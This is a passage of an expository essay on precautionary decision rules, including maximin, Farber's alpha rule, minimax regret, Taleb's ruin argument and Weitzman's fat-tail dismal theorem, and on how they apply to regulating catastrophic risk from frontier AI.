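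He thought climate change met them. The climate is too complex for reliable probabilities, the damage might be catastrophic, and the world economy could manage the cost of stabilizing emissions.

Gardiner also requires the threat to be realistic. Without this test, a regulator would have to guard against any disaster anyone could imagine. But Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, points out that dismissing an outcome as unrealistic is a judgment about its probability, and the principle is meant for cases where nobody can make such judgments. He answers that people may know that some outcomes have a trivial chance of happening without being able to assign probabilities to the rest.

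That works, but a catastrophe decides the whole choice if it just passes the test and counts for nothing if it just fails. Dominitz and Manski (2026), in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, show that an obvious remedy can go badly wrong. The remedy is to give each scenario a weight between 0 and 1 according to how seriously people should take it, multiply its outcomes by that weight, and then apply maximin. If all the outcomes are gains, a lower weight shrinks them, so the least credible scenario can become the "worst" one and decide the choice. If a scenario has a weight of zero, every option scores zero and they all tie. Maximin therefore needs someone to draw a sharp line between realistic and unrealistic threats.

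*There is no core to precaution* (2009) rejects the view that Gardiner found the core of precaution, arguing that his principle doesn't match people's intuitions about the central cases. It suggests that a set of precautionary practices from navigation matches them better, and argues that nobody can rank such practices from weak to strong.

### Four objections and Sunstein's answers

Sunstein is best known in this debate as a critic of precaution, but here he partly defends maximin. He considers four objections to it, starting with the one he finds weakest.

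The first objection is that the argument is trivial. If people can remove an unknown chance of catastrophe for a dollar, they should obviously pay it, and they don't need a theory to see that. Sunstein agrees that real disputes are rarely like this. Governments that followed maximin on climate change, Gardiner's own leading example, would spend enormous sums immediately, and the resulting energy prices would push people into unemployment and poverty. Sunstein therefore finds it implausible that governments should care little about what they would give up.

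Economists objected to Rawls that only an infinitely risk-averse person would use maximin. Someone following the rule would turn down a 99.9999% chance of great wealth with a 0.0001% chance of something terrible, and choose instead a 60% chance of a very bad outcome with a 40% chance of one just short of terrible, which seems absurd. Sunstein replies that the example only works because it states the odds, and that defenders of maximin recommend it for cases where nobody knows them. He concedes that the objection may succeed where people know the chance of the worst outcome falls in a very low range, such as 0.02% to 0.05%.

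Some economists deny that Knightian uncertainty exists. Milton Friedman held that we can treat people as if they gave every conceivable event a probability, which an observer could infer from their choices. Sunstein answers that an observer could also infer probabilities from his two Labradors' choices about cars and strangers, but this wouldn't show that the dogs knew the odds. He sees no good basis for saying whether the chance of horrific harm from AI within 50 years is 10%, 20%, 40% or 60%.

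Sunstein is right that a number inferred from a choice cannot justify the choice. Treating every possibility as equally likely does not help either, and he calls it essentially arbitrary. For example, a regulator who lists "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe" would put the chance of catastrophe at one half. If the regulator instead lists "misuse", "loss of control" and "no catastrophe", the estimate rises to two thirds, although nothing about the world has changed.

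The objection Sunstein takes most seriously is that pure Knightian uncertainty is rare. Regulators of food or workplaces can usually count past accidents. Even with a new danger, they may be able to say that the chance of catastrophe is between 1% and 5%. He accepts this and concludes that Gardiner's argument applies only to exotic cases, but he thinks we now face some of them.

*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) argues that the precautionary principle is better justified by the view that worse outcomes deserve extra weight, even when their probabilities are known, than by a dislike of unknown probabilities. A regulator who accepted this view could be cautious about a catastrophe with a known 2% chance, so it would matter much less whether AI's dangers count as Knightian uncertainty. The regulator could also give the worst case more weight without ignoring other outcomes.

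### Breakeven analysis and lost miracles

A regulator who has only a range of estimates can sometimes decide without maximin. Sunstein recommends *breakeven analysis*, checking whether a measure would be worth its cost across the whole range. If a cybersecurity rule costs $100 million and its benefits lie somewhere between $150 million and $5 billion, the government should adopt it, even without knowing where in that range the benefits fall.

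The same method works with a range of probabilities. Suppose a rule would entirely prevent a catastrophe that would cost $1 trillion and has between a 1% and 5% chance of happening. The rule's expected benefit is then between $10 billion and $50 billion. A regulator concerned only with expected losses should adopt the rule if it costs $5 billion and reject it if it costs $100 billion. If it costs $20 billion, the decision depends on where in the range the probability falls. Breakeven analysis is no help if both the costs and the benefits of a technology could be anything from zero to an enormous sum, which is how many people see advanced AI.

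For such cases, Sunstein suggests roughly comparing how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes with what people would lose by avoiding it. Suppose that, compared with a ban, allowing a technology could bring anything from a loss of $10 million a year to a gain of $2 billion. Under maximin the government should ban it, but a country can easily bear a loss of $10 million, so Sunstein would allow it. If the worst case were a matter of life and death and the possible gain were small, maximin would be much more attractive.

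He warns especially against giving up what he calls "miracles", very large benefits that a new technology might bring. If two options have similar worst cases and one has a far better best case, he would choose by the best case. Another problem is that a society may face many possible catastrophes at once. If it spends heavily to remove one whose probability is unknown, it may have nothing left for a very bad but not catastrophic danger that has a 90% chance of happening.

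Sunstein still sees a place for worst-case reasoning. He thinks maximin makes most sense when one option's worst case is much worse than the other's, their possible gains are not hugely different, and the precaution doesn't itself cause very large losses. He thinks regulators must use judgment in the hardest cases, because decision theory does not provide an answer. But he considers strong protective measures reasonable when the probability of a genuine catastrophe is unknown and it would be imprudent to wait and learn, and he names AI as a possible example. He accepts that this may sometimes mean taking too many precautions.

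### Farber's rule for weighing the best and worst cases

The legal scholar Farber (2012), in *Uncertainty*, proposes a more exact way to take the gains into account. Under the *α-precautionary principle*, officials answer three questions. What is the best outcome plausible enough to consider? What is the worst? And how pessimistic should they be in balancing the two? The answer to the last question is a weight, α, between 0 and 1. If doing nothing would cause harm *H*<sub>W</sub> in the worst case and *H*<sub>B</sub> in the best case, officials treat its cost as:

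α*H*<sub>W</sub> + (1 − α)*H*<sub>B</sub>

With α at 1, only the worst case matters, and the rule becomes ordinary maximin.

Here is how it works for a choice between a strict AI rule and no rule. Say the strict rule leads to an outcome between −1 and 5, and having no rule leads to one between −100 and 20. With weight *w* on the worst case, the scores are:

- Strict rule: −1 × *w* + 5 × (1 − *w*) = 5 − 6*w*
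- No rule: −100 × *w* + 20 × (1 − *w*) = 20 − 120*w*

The strict rule is the better choice when 114*w* is greater than 15, or when *w* is above about 0.13. An official who puts a weight of 0.1 on the worst case would leave AI unregulated, and one who puts 0.2 on it would choose the strict rule. An official can therefore be fairly optimistic and still prefer the strict rule.

The result is sensitive to the figures. If the best case without a rule is 200 instead of 20, the strict rule is preferred only when the weight on the worst case is above 0.66. If the best case stays at 20 but the worst is −1,000 instead of −100, a weight of 0.015 is enough. Two officials with the same temperament could reach opposite conclusions because they disagree about which outcomes are plausible.

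The choice also changes if there is a middle option. A narrower rule that covers only the most dangerous uses, with outcomes ranging from −10 to 18, would beat both alternatives for any weight between about 0.02 and 0.59. Under plain maximin, an official would still have to pick the strict rule, because its worst outcome, −1, is better than −10. Farber's principle therefore fits moderate regulation much better than maximin does.

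Farber applied the principle to two problems. For climate change, it led to strong precaution even under optimistic assumptions. Farber took the worst case to be a loss of $1,000 trillion and the best case to be a *benefit* of $1 trillion from warming, and put only 1% of the weight on the worst case. The expected-cost figure for doing nothing still came to about $9 trillion. For nanotechnology, which might bring new cancer treatments and clean water as well as unknown health hazards, Farber favoured safety research and limits on some public exposure but opposed holding back research and development. AI resembles both, since people fear a catastrophe from it and hope for very large gains.

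The main attraction of the principle is that politicians and the public can understand the questions. But α is not a probability, and no measurement can show that 0.2 is right and 0.1 is wrong. Officials could choose a value that gives the answer they already want, so Farber suggests that a central oversight office set benchmark values. The method also ignores every outcome between the extremes, so two policies with the same best and worst cases get the same score even if one usually turns out well and the other badly.

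### Minimax regret and unpleasant surprises

*Minimax regret* is another rule that needs no probabilities. An option's regret is how much worse its outcome is than that of the best option in the same circumstances. The regulator chooses the option whose largest possible regret is smallest.

In the original example, suppose the low figures apply if AI proves dangerous and the high ones if it proves safe. If AI is dangerous, leaving it unregulated gives −100 where the strict rule would have given −1, a regret of 99. If AI is safe, the strict rule gives 5 where no rule would have given 20, a regret of 15. A regulator who wants to minimize the largest regret therefore picks the strict rule. But if the best case without a rule is 200, the strict rule's regret rises to 195, and the same regulator should leave AI unregulated. Maximin favors the strict rule in both versions because it compares only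 the worst outcomes and ignores the lost gains.

No theorem establishes which of these methods a regulator ought to use. In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Dominitz and Manski explain that nearly everyone agrees on the first step, which is to discard any option that is never better than another and sometimes worse. After that, there are reasonable ways to choose but no best one. In their 2026 paper, they find that minimax regret, unlike maximin, still gives sensible results when scenarios have different weights.

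Dominitz and Manski also consider ignorance, where some possible outcomes are missing from the list. They add a catch-all scenario for whatever nobody has thought of and assume limits on how much better or worse one option could be than another in that scenario. They treat the precautionary principle as the assumption that surprises from the less familiar option will mostly be unpleasant.

In the version where leaving AI unregulated could bring 200, suppose the catch-all scenario has a weight of 0.5 and having no rule could turn out as much as 500 worse in it than the strict rule. The weighted regret of having no rule is then 250, which is more than the strict rule's 195, so the regulator should now choose the strict rule. This conclusion depends on the assumption that surprises could make having no rule much worse than the strict rule. That is plausible for a climate pushed outside its usual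 range, but less obvious for AI, which might also produce cures that nobody has thought of.

### Does AI meet Rawls's conditions?

Several legal scholars think AI meets the conditions for choosing by the worst case, or comes close enough. Arbel, Tokson and Lin, in *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, call AI precisely the type of technology that suits a maximin strategy, because its future is uncertain and many experts see a substantial risk of catastrophe. By "systemic" regulation they mean rules for the technology itself, including its research and development, as well as for particular uses such as credit scoring. They want officials to oversee and approve systems in advance, but not to ban AI research.

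The condition that the worst outcome be unacceptable is the easiest to meet, since the feared outcome is human extinction. It is less clear whether the condition about probabilities is met. In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, Tokson (2024) argues that lawmakers should not wait for precise figures before they act, but also that experts can estimate the chance of extinction by multiplying the chances of the steps leading to it, such as the development of an extremely capable AI and a failure to align it with human goals. Whether such estimates are reliable is disputed. If they are, regulators can weigh expected losses and have less need for maximin. If they are not, the case for maximin is stronger, but Tokson can't use the estimates to show that the danger is substantial. The two arguments fit together best if the estimates are good enough to show that extinction is a realistic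 threat but too rough for ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

The obvious difficulty is the condition that gains above the floor matter little. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) describes the stakes of a proposed treaty under which governments would stop work that brings superintelligence closer. Wrongly refusing to sign leads to extinction, while governments that wrongly sign risk losing economic, scientific, medical, political and military benefits for their countries, which may also fall behind those that don't sign or don't comply. Losing a possible cure would not be a small matter to someone with an incurable disease.

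Arbel and colleagues give four replies to this difficulty:

- Many of AI's benefits bring harms with them, such as growth that puts people out of work, and regulation does not have to stop all use of AI.
- It can be right to prevent a catastrophe even at the price of enormous gains. Human life is already very valuable, and people will go on innovating without extremely capable AI.
- If an asteroid or a lethal pandemic threatened humanity and AI could help, governments could relax the rules.
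- There is a moral duty to err on the side of caution with human survival, and future generations could still decide to speed up.

The accompanying harms reduce the net gain from AI, but that gain could still be large. The three scholars list earlier diagnosis of disease among AI's benefits, and this does not depend on mass unemployment. They acknowledge a practical weakness in the reply about emergencies, which is that a government might relax its rules too late for anyone to develop what it needed. They answer that slightly better preparation for an uncertain emergency cannot justify having no regulation.

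Their claims about survival are stronger, but they amount to dropping Rawls's condition about gains. Someone can reasonably hold that extinction is so bad that people should give up even huge benefits to avoid it, but this judgment about how to compare two very large stakes needs its own defence.

The most useful reply is that regulation need not be a ban. The gains condition applies only to the benefits lost through a particular precaution. If a developer has to spend three months testing a frontier model for its ability to help make biological weapons, society loses three months of that model's benefits. People might well care little about that loss compared with a mass killing. A permanent worldwide halt would be much harder to justify on Rawls's terms, because it would give up nearly all the gains from more advanced AI. Tokson allows that regulation would be unjustified if policymakers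 judged that the benefits it impeded outweighed AI's harms. A strict follower of maximin could not say this, so Tokson's actual position is closer to Farber's.

Maximin also has trouble with narrow precautions, such as testing, that might make extinction less likely without ruling it out. The worst case is extinction with or without the tests, so the two options tie, however much the tests reduce the danger. A regulator using maximin can break the tie only by deciding that extinction is no longer realistic once the tests are in place. Most proposed AI rules lower the chance of disaster without eliminating it, and a regulator has to consider probabilities, at least roughly, to count this as a benefit.

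### One release or all of them?

Regulators also have to decide what counts as a single choice. One version of the precautionary principle requires decision-makers to avoid policies with a suitable likelihood of very serious harm. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argues that this version can lead to opposite conclusions depending on whether regulators consider one AI system or the whole series of systems.

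Suppose the law requires precaution when the chance of catastrophe is above 1%, and each new model adds a chance of 0.1%. No single release reaches the threshold, and each one brings benefits, so a regulator who considers them one at a time will approve them all. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 releases causes a catastrophe is about 9.5%. A regulator who had considered the whole series would have called for precaution at the start. Gardiner's test has the same weakness, because extinction may seem unrealistic for each model but realistic for all of them together.

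Vredenburgh links this to Atoosa Kasirzadeh's distinction between two types of existential risk from AI. A *decisive* risk is the chance of an abrupt, large-scale event that destroys humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. It resembles the risk of nuclear war, which the few people who control the weapons could start deliberately. An *accumulative* risk grows as many AI systems spread through politics, the economy and the military and gradually weaken the institutions people depend on, until some shock brings them down, as in a financial crisis. The problem of scope is clearest for accumulative risks, but decisive risks can also build up through a series of models, each slightly more advanced than the last.

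Decisive and accumulative risks call for different precautions. A government might respond to a decisive risk after a serious accident frightened the public into demanding controls. With an accumulative risk, there may be no such warning. Before the financial crisis, banks gradually held less cash in reserve, but a bank that ran short could borrow from others, so its troubles did not lead to stricter rules. For AI, Vredenburgh recommends monitoring whole systems and testing how well they withstand shocks, as central banks now do with stress tests. Nobody has yet worked out how to do this well.

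Vredenburgh doubts that politicians will choose the wider view, given how short-sighted they have been about climate change. The precautionary principle does not specify how many decisions to consider together, but lawmakers could. For instance, they could require a regulator to assess the combined risk from all frontier models each year, as well as the risk from each new one.

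## Do ruin and fat tails overturn ordinary cost-benefit analysis?

In Vredenburgh's example, the small risks from 100 AI releases add up to a large one. Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former options trader who writes about rare events, and his colleagues use the same arithmetic in *The Precautionary Principle* (2014) to argue that governments should not weigh costs against benefits at all when an activity could end in ruin. The economist Martin Weitzman reached a related result for climate change. He proved that, under certain assumptions, the expected value of protection against catastrophe has no finite limit. If either argument works for AI, a regulator has little use for Sunstein's breakeven analysis.

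### Ruin from repeated risks

Ruin is a loss from which there is no recovery. A gambler who has lost everything cannot return to the table, and an extinct species does not come back. If an activity carries a probability *p* of ruin each time, and the risks are independent, the chance of surviving *n* rounds is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The chance of ruin is therefore:

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

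If the chance of ruin in each round, *p*, is 1 in 10,000, the cumulative chance is about 1% after 100 rounds, 10% after 1,000, 63% after 10,000 and 99% after 50,000. Taleb and colleagues conclude that people should treat any genuine risk of ruin as if it were inevitable. They point out that someone who accepts such a risk once because it is small has the same reason to accept it the next time.

But the formula assumes that the risk stays the same. Suppose it is 1% in the first round and halves in every round after that. The risks then never add up to more than 2%, and the chance of surviving forever is about 98%. If the risk falls more slowly, so that in each round it is 1% divided by the round number, the sum grows without limit and ruin is certain in the end. Even then, the chance of ruin within a million rounds is only about 13%. This arithmetic doesn't show whether safety research could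 make the risk from AI fall fast enough.

Eventual ruin is also a poor test of a policy because humanity faces it anyway. Suppose asteroids, volcanoes and other natural dangers have a 1 in a million chance of causing extinction each year. Humanity would then survive for a million years on average, but it would eventually die out whatever it did about AI. If AI added a constant risk of 1 in 10,000 a year, the average would fall to about 9,900 years. That would be an enormous loss and a strong reason to reduce the risk, but it is a difference of degree, which a regulator can compare with other gains and losses.

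Taleb and colleagues make a stronger argument when they warn against relying on a good record. One player surviving Russian roulette doesn't show that the game is safe. If 100 AI releases pass without a catastrophe, the risk per release could still be 3%, because at that risk there is about a 5% chance of 100 releases in a row without one. A fairly short clean record can rule out a large risk, but ruling out a small risk takes a very long one.

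### Is the cost of ruin infinite?

Taleb and colleagues need more than the repeated-risk formula to rule out cost-benefit analysis. They also need to count extinction as an infinite harm, which they do by adding up destruction over the time it lasts, since extinction lasts forever. Any probability above zero multiplied by infinity is still infinity, and they take gains to be finite, so no gain can make up for even a tiny chance of extinction.

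This step fails for several reasons. Extinction takes away the future that people would otherwise have had, and that future would have ended at some point. If people face a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying out each year from other causes, they can expect about 10,000 more years. Extinction now would take away those years, a vast but finite loss.

The argument also treats gains and losses differently. A technology that permanently removed another cause of extinction, such as asteroid strikes, would bring a benefit as lasting as the harm of extinction. If the harm is infinite, so is that benefit, and subtracting one infinity from another gives no definite answer. This matters for AI because some people hope it will help prevent pandemics and other disasters.

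If extinction had an infinite cost, a 1 in 10 chance of it would also be no worse than a 1 in a billion chance, since both would have an infinite expected cost. A regulator could not justify a safety test that reduced the danger without removing it, which was also a problem with maximin. Taleb and colleagues avoid this result for everyday activities by treating some risks as practically zero, on the grounds that the Earth has survived trillions of natural variations. But someone has to decide how small a chance counts as zero, and that decision relies on probabilities again.

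One part of their argument does not depend on treating ruin as infinitely bad. They observe that destroying a whole system is more than ten times as bad as destroying a tenth of it. After a disaster that killed a tenth of humanity, the survivors could rebuild. A cost-benefit analysis that measured harm in proportion to deaths would miss this, but an analyst can correct it by giving extinction much more weight.

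### Does AI belong in the ruin category?

Taleb and colleagues apply their principle only to harm that could spread through a whole system and destroy it. This is how they answer the paralysis objection. A pedestrian may die crossing the road, but that death does not cause everyone else to die, so the principle does not apply. They set out the difference between ordinary risk and ruin in a table. Some of its rows describe the right response, such as "avoid at all costs", and others describe the danger itself. Here are the main rows of the second type, with an assessment of frontier AI added:

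| Ordinary risk | Risk of ruin | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Localized harm | Systemic harm | Systemic for loss of control or an engineered pandemic, localized for most product failures |
| Recoverable | Irreversible | Irreversible if a dangerous model's weights become public, though developers can fix many other faults |
| Independent factors | Interconnected factors | Interconnected, because many products run on a few models and share their flaws |
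| Thin tails | Fat tails | Unknown, because there is no record of very large losses from AI |
| Bottom-up tinkering | Top-down engineering | Some of each, because developers work by trial and error but may release a model to millions of people at once |
| Evolved | Human-made | Human-made |

AI clearly meets the table's criteria of interconnection and human origin. But human origin counts for little, because vaccines are human-made too and Taleb and colleagues exempt them as posing no systemic risk. The criteria of systemic and irreversible harm matter most, and AI meets them only in certain scenarios, so a regulator still has to judge whether those scenarios are plausible.

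People who take extreme risks seriously can disagree about which technologies call for more than ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Taleb and colleagues think such analysis is suitable for small amounts of nuclear power, whose dangers are local and well studied. They want severe limits on genetically modified crops, because modified plants can spread and cross-breed with wild ones, and nobody could then separate them. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) is much less worried about these crops. He reasons that nature has already tried countless combinations of genes, so a plant bred for human purposes is unlikely to displace wild plants that have survived millions of years of competition. Taleb and colleagues reply to arguments of this kind that genetic engineering skips the slow, local selection that weeds out harmful variants. The mathematics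 of ruin cannot settle this dispute, because it is about how genes spread.

### Fat tails and the losses of banks

In a thin-tailed distribution, such as body weight, the probability of an outcome falls at least exponentially as the outcome gets more extreme. No adult weighs ten times the average. In a fat-tailed distribution, the probability falls more slowly, typically as a power of the outcome's size, and one case can dominate the total. Wealth is an example, since Taleb and colleagues note that a single person can be richer than the poorest two billion people.

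Stock market crashes show the danger of assuming thin tails. On 19 October 1987, American share prices fell by 23%. If daily changes followed a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1%, that fall would have been 23 standard deviations from the average, and nobody should expect to see one like it in the lifetime of the universe. Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, cites the market crises of 1987, 1998 and 2008 as reminders that supposedly impossible events do happen.

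The standard example of a fat tail is the Pareto distribution. Once a loss has passed some threshold *u*, the chance that it also passes a larger amount *x* is (*u*/*x*)<sup>*a*</sup>. The exponent *a* controls how fast the tail thins out, with a lower *a* meaning a fatter tail. The average of all losses beyond the threshold is:

*u* × *a*/(*a* − 1)

The average is 1.5 times the threshold if *a* is 3 and 11 times the threshold if *a* is 1.1. If *a* is 1 or less, there is no finite average.

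With a tail like this, the worst event so far is a poor guide to the next record. Conte and Kelly (2021), in *Understanding the Improbable*, compare the intensity of hurricanes with the damage they cause. The central air pressure of the most intense hurricane on record was only about 1% lower than that of the previous record holder, which suggests a thin tail. The gaps in damage are larger. Adjusted for changes such as growth in population and wealth, damage from the most destructive American hurricane since 1980 was 10% higher than damage from the second, which was 44% higher than damage from the third. A normal distribution fitted to hurricane damage puts the worst 1% of storms above $31.1 billion, yet 3 of 71 storms exceeded that figure.

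Banks used to measure their trading risk mainly by *value at risk*, the loss they expect to exceed only in a small fraction of cases. Suppose two banks each expect to lose more than $10 million on one trading day in a hundred, but the first has a Pareto tail with *a* at 3 and the second has one with *a* at 1.1. On its worst 1% of days, the first bank loses $15 million on average and the second loses $110 million. Both have the same value at risk because it marks only where the worst days begin. A trader could exploit this by making bets that rarely fail but lose a fortune when they do.

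*Expected shortfall* is the average loss in those worst cases. After the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for banks, criticized value at risk for failing to capture tail risk. Its 2016 standard replaced value at risk at the 99% level with expected shortfall over the worst 2.5% of cases. For a normal distribution, the two measures are almost equal. For a Pareto tail, expected shortfall is about 10% higher when *a* is 3 and nearly five times as high when *a* is 1.1.

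AI safety tests have a similar problem. A developer might report that its model gives dangerous answers to 1 in 1,000 harmful requests. Like value at risk, that figure gives the frequency of failures but not how bad the worst ones could be. The expected harm would be more useful to a regulator but is much harder to estimate, because it depends on the rarest cases. Even for banks with plenty of data, a small error in *a* changes the estimate substantially. Raising *a* from 1.1 to 1.2 cuts the average loss beyond the threshold from 11 times that threshold to 6 times.

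Data on ordinary events often cannot show which type of tail is right. Weitzman (2011), in *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, illustrates this with the warming that would eventually follow a doubling of carbon dioxide. He fits a normal and a Pareto distribution to the same two estimates, a 50% chance of at least 3°C and a 15% chance of at least 4.5°C. The chance of at least 6°C is still fairly close under the two distributions, at 2% for the normal and 6% for the Pareto. The chance of at least 10°C is less than one in a million under the normal and 1.4% under the Pareto, about 20,000 times as high.

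### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Taleb and colleagues argue that doubts about a model are a reason for more caution, because they widen the range of possible outcomes and so make ruin more likely, no matter how much better the good outcomes become. Weitzman had already formalized a version of this idea in his *dismal theorem*.

First, uncertainty about a distribution fattens its tail. Suppose forecasters believe an outcome is normally distributed, with a 99% chance that its standard deviation is 1 and a 1% chance that it is 3. If it is 1, the chance of a result at least six units below the average is about one in a billion. If it is 3, the chance is about 2.3%, because six units is then only two standard deviations. Overall, the chance is about 1 in 4,400, and nearly all of it comes from the unlikely case that the standard deviation is 3.

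Weitzman lets the standard deviation take any positive value, starts from a common assumption meant to represent ignorance about it, and assumes that forecasters have a finite number of past observations. Averaging over the possible normal distributions produces a Student-t distribution, whose tail falls only as a power of the distance from the center. More observations thin the tail, but no finite number makes it thin in the technical sense. Forecasters can learn a lot about common outcomes from experience but very little about outcomes that have hardly ever happened.

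*Marginal utility* is the value to someone of a little more consumption. Economists often assume that it equals *C*<sup>−*η*</sup>, where *C* is consumption and *η* measures aversion to risk. If *η* is 2, a person whose consumption falls by half values an extra dollar four times as much, and someone left with a hundredth of today's consumption values it 10,000 times as much. As consumption approaches zero, the value of an extra dollar grows without limit.

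Finally, Weitzman combines the two. Let *y* be the logarithm of future consumption, with today's consumption set at 1, and let *f*(*y*) be its probability density. The amount of consumption people would give up today for one guaranteed extra unit in the future is proportional to:

∫ e<sup>−*ηy*</sup> *f*(*y*) d*y*

A collapse in consumption corresponds to a very negative *y*. As *y* falls, the first factor grows exponentially, while the probability shrinks only as a power of |*y*|. The exponential growth eventually outpaces the decline in probability, so the total is infinite. With a normal distribution whose standard deviation is known, the probability shrinks fast enough to keep the total finite.

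Weitzman puts a floor under consumption, so the amount people would pay stays finite. He ties this floor to how much society values avoiding its own destruction, and proves that as that valuation rises without limit, so does the expected value of an extra unit of future consumption. He calls the result a "generalized precautionary principle" for situations where the possible losses have no clear limit. Unlike Taleb and colleagues, he does not need to assume that extinction is an infinite loss.

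### Which objections succeed?

Nordhaus objects that the standard utility function implies absurd choices about tiny risks. Suppose people could pay $10 trillion to deflect a killer asteroid that might hit the Earth. Under that function, they should pay even if the chance of a collision were 1 in 10<sup>20</sup>, or far smaller. No society behaves like this, and few people think it should. The example also counts against treating ruin as infinitely bad.

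Nordhaus also shows that a fat tail alone is not enough to produce an infinite result. In a simplified version of the model, where consumption has a Pareto tail near zero, risk aversion must be greater than one plus the Pareto exponent, so the tail must be very fat or people must be very averse to risk. To estimate the tail, Nordhaus examined falls in output per person over ten-year periods in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. The estimated exponent was about 4.2 for all economic disasters and about 2.4 for falls of more than 70%. With an exponent of 3, the theorem would hold only if risk aversion were above 4, which is higher than economists normally find.

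This is useful evidence against assuming the worst, but it has little bearing on a global catastrophe, because the countries in the sample could still trade with the rest of the world or receive help from it. The estimated exponent was also lower for the most extreme falls, where the data were thinnest. There are no comparable data on catastrophes from AI.

Nordhaus's most practical contribution is a test for whether an extreme tail makes a decision impossible. For example, officials might ban building within 100 metres of an earthquake fault, based on earthquakes with at least a 1% chance of occurring each year. They then repeat the analysis with the cutoff lowered to 0.1%, then 0.01%, and so on. Under *weak tail dominance*, including rarer earthquakes changes the safe distance a good deal, but it eventually settles. Under *strong tail dominance*, the distance keeps growing, to 200 metres,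 then 400, then 1,000, and no best rule exists. The dismal theorem describes the strong case. Nordhaus found no convincing example of it, though he named "robotic enslavement" among the exotic possibilities that justify paying attention to tails.

Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, sorts the objections into three groups and finds only one group convincing. Critics in the first group say the theorem is irrelevant to policy, because the first unit of protection can have infinite value without justifying infinite spending. Suppose future consumption has a 1% chance of being zero and will otherwise equal today's. If *η* is 2, the first penny saved for the future is infinitely valuable, but the best amount to save is only about 13% of today's consumption, because even modest savings would keep people alive.

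Millner answers that this assumes people can set aside something certain to survive the catastrophe. With climate change, governments can only improve the odds. If the tail remains fat enough under every policy, the value of the whole effort can be infinite as well. The same is true of an AI catastrophe, since nobody can store goods for use after human extinction.

The second group of critics denies that the tail is fat, for instance because physics may limit how far temperatures can rise in a given time. Millner accepts that Weitzman's way of representing ignorance is questionable but points out that a limit on temperature does not by itself limit losses. Many climate models imply that people would still consume something at temperatures high enough to boil their blood. If consumption can instead reach zero at a physically possible temperature, the result is again infinite.

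Millner thinks the third group is right to reject the utility function. If marginal utility stays finite as consumption approaches zero, the infinity disappears even when the tail is fat. Pindyck's *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (2010) argues for such a limit on the grounds that zero consumption usually means death, and people do not place an infinite value on avoiding a small risk of death.

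Pindyck uses a very simple model in which warming of *T* degrees divides consumption by 1 + *T*. The model has two versions. The fat-tailed one uses a Pareto distribution and the thin-tailed one an exponential distribution, and both give about a 10% chance of at least 4.5°C. If marginal utility stops rising at a certain temperature, his formulas give these expected values, where 1 is the value of an extra unit of consumption today:

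| Marginal utility stops rising at | Consumption lost at that point | Fat tail | Thin tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5°C | 83% | 7.9 | 10.4 |
| 10°C | 91% | 12.8 | 12.7 |
| 15°C | 94% | 17.0 | 13.0 |
| 50°C | 98% | 39.3 | 13.0 |
| Never | – | Infinite | 13.0 |

The thin tail gives a stronger case for action than the fat tail when the limit is 5°C, because it puts more probability on moderate warming. The type of tail hardly matters at 10°C, but at 50°C the fat tail triples the value of protection. Pindyck is therefore right that a fat tail does not automatically justify more precaution. The table also supports Weitzman, because the fat-tailed result depends heavily on where the limit is set.

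### What remains once losses have a limit

Weitzman answers his critics by calling infinity a "side show". In Weitzman (2009), *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, he agrees that economists can easily remove it by changing the utility function or cutting off the tail, but they then get a large finite number that depends on how they made the change, and they have little evidence for choosing one way over another. He concludes that economists should still do cost-benefit analysis but should test many assumptions about extreme outcomes and be more modest about their advice.

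A simple calculation shows how much depends on the limit. In Weitzman's model, a number *λ* represents how much consumption people would trade for a lower chance of destruction. If *λ* is 100, they would need about 1% more consumption to accept an extra 1 in 10,000 chance of death. That is roughly what studies of ordinary risks to individual lives suggest. The loss of a whole civilization presumably deserves a higher number, but nobody knows how much higher. If *η* is 2 and the catastrophe has probability *q*, the share of consumption worth giving up to prevent it is:

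*λq*/(1 + *λq*)

| Value of *λ* | Catastrophe with a 0.01% chance | Catastrophe with a 0.5% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 33% |
| 1,000 | 9% | 83% |
| 10,000 | 50% | 98% |

Weitzman gives the 83% figure himself. Someone who chose a *λ* of 100 instead would recommend less than half as much, and neither could prove the other wrong. The results of climate studies can also depend on such choices. According to Conte and Kelly, one study found it worth paying 10% of consumption to prevent all warming if consumption could not fall below 0.5% of its present level, and 99% if it could fall to a ten-millionth of that level. Another study, which limited the temperature instead and assumed milder damage, found 3% to 5% whether the limit was 20°C or 50°C. Analysts therefore have to check whether the choice of limit affects their result.

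These models are also harder to apply to AI because they treat catastrophe as very low consumption per person, while extinction leaves no people to consume anything. Millner points out that the standard approach cannot properly account for changes in population, so economists who want to include extinction must decide how much the existence of future people matters. He also finds that adding up many individuals' preferences can make society's aversion to catastrophe unlimited, even if no individual's is. The most risk-averse people can then decide the result, even if they are a tiny minority. Data on AI cannot settle these questions, because they are about values.

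Weitzman argues that when experts disagree, a policymaker who gives equal credence to a fat-tailed model and a thin-tailed one should lean towards the fat-tailed one, because the consequences of being wrong are much worse on that side. Pindyck's formulas suggest that how far to lean depends on where marginal utility is limited. With the limit at 50°C, the average of the two models is about 26, twice the thin-tailed figure. With the limit at 10°C, averaging makes almost no difference. The argument therefore gives a regulator a reason to take the more alarming model seriously, but not to ignore the other one.

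In 2009, Weitzman listed "runaway computer systems" among about half a dozen possible catastrophes to which his theorem might apply. He considered climate change more worrying than any of them, but he explained why only for genetically modified crops and asteroids, whose dangers he thought were better understood. People have records of past asteroid collisions and can track asteroids' orbits. Judged by how well the danger is understood, advanced AI is closer to climate change than to asteroids, because there is little past experience to learn from and no agreed limit on the possible damage.

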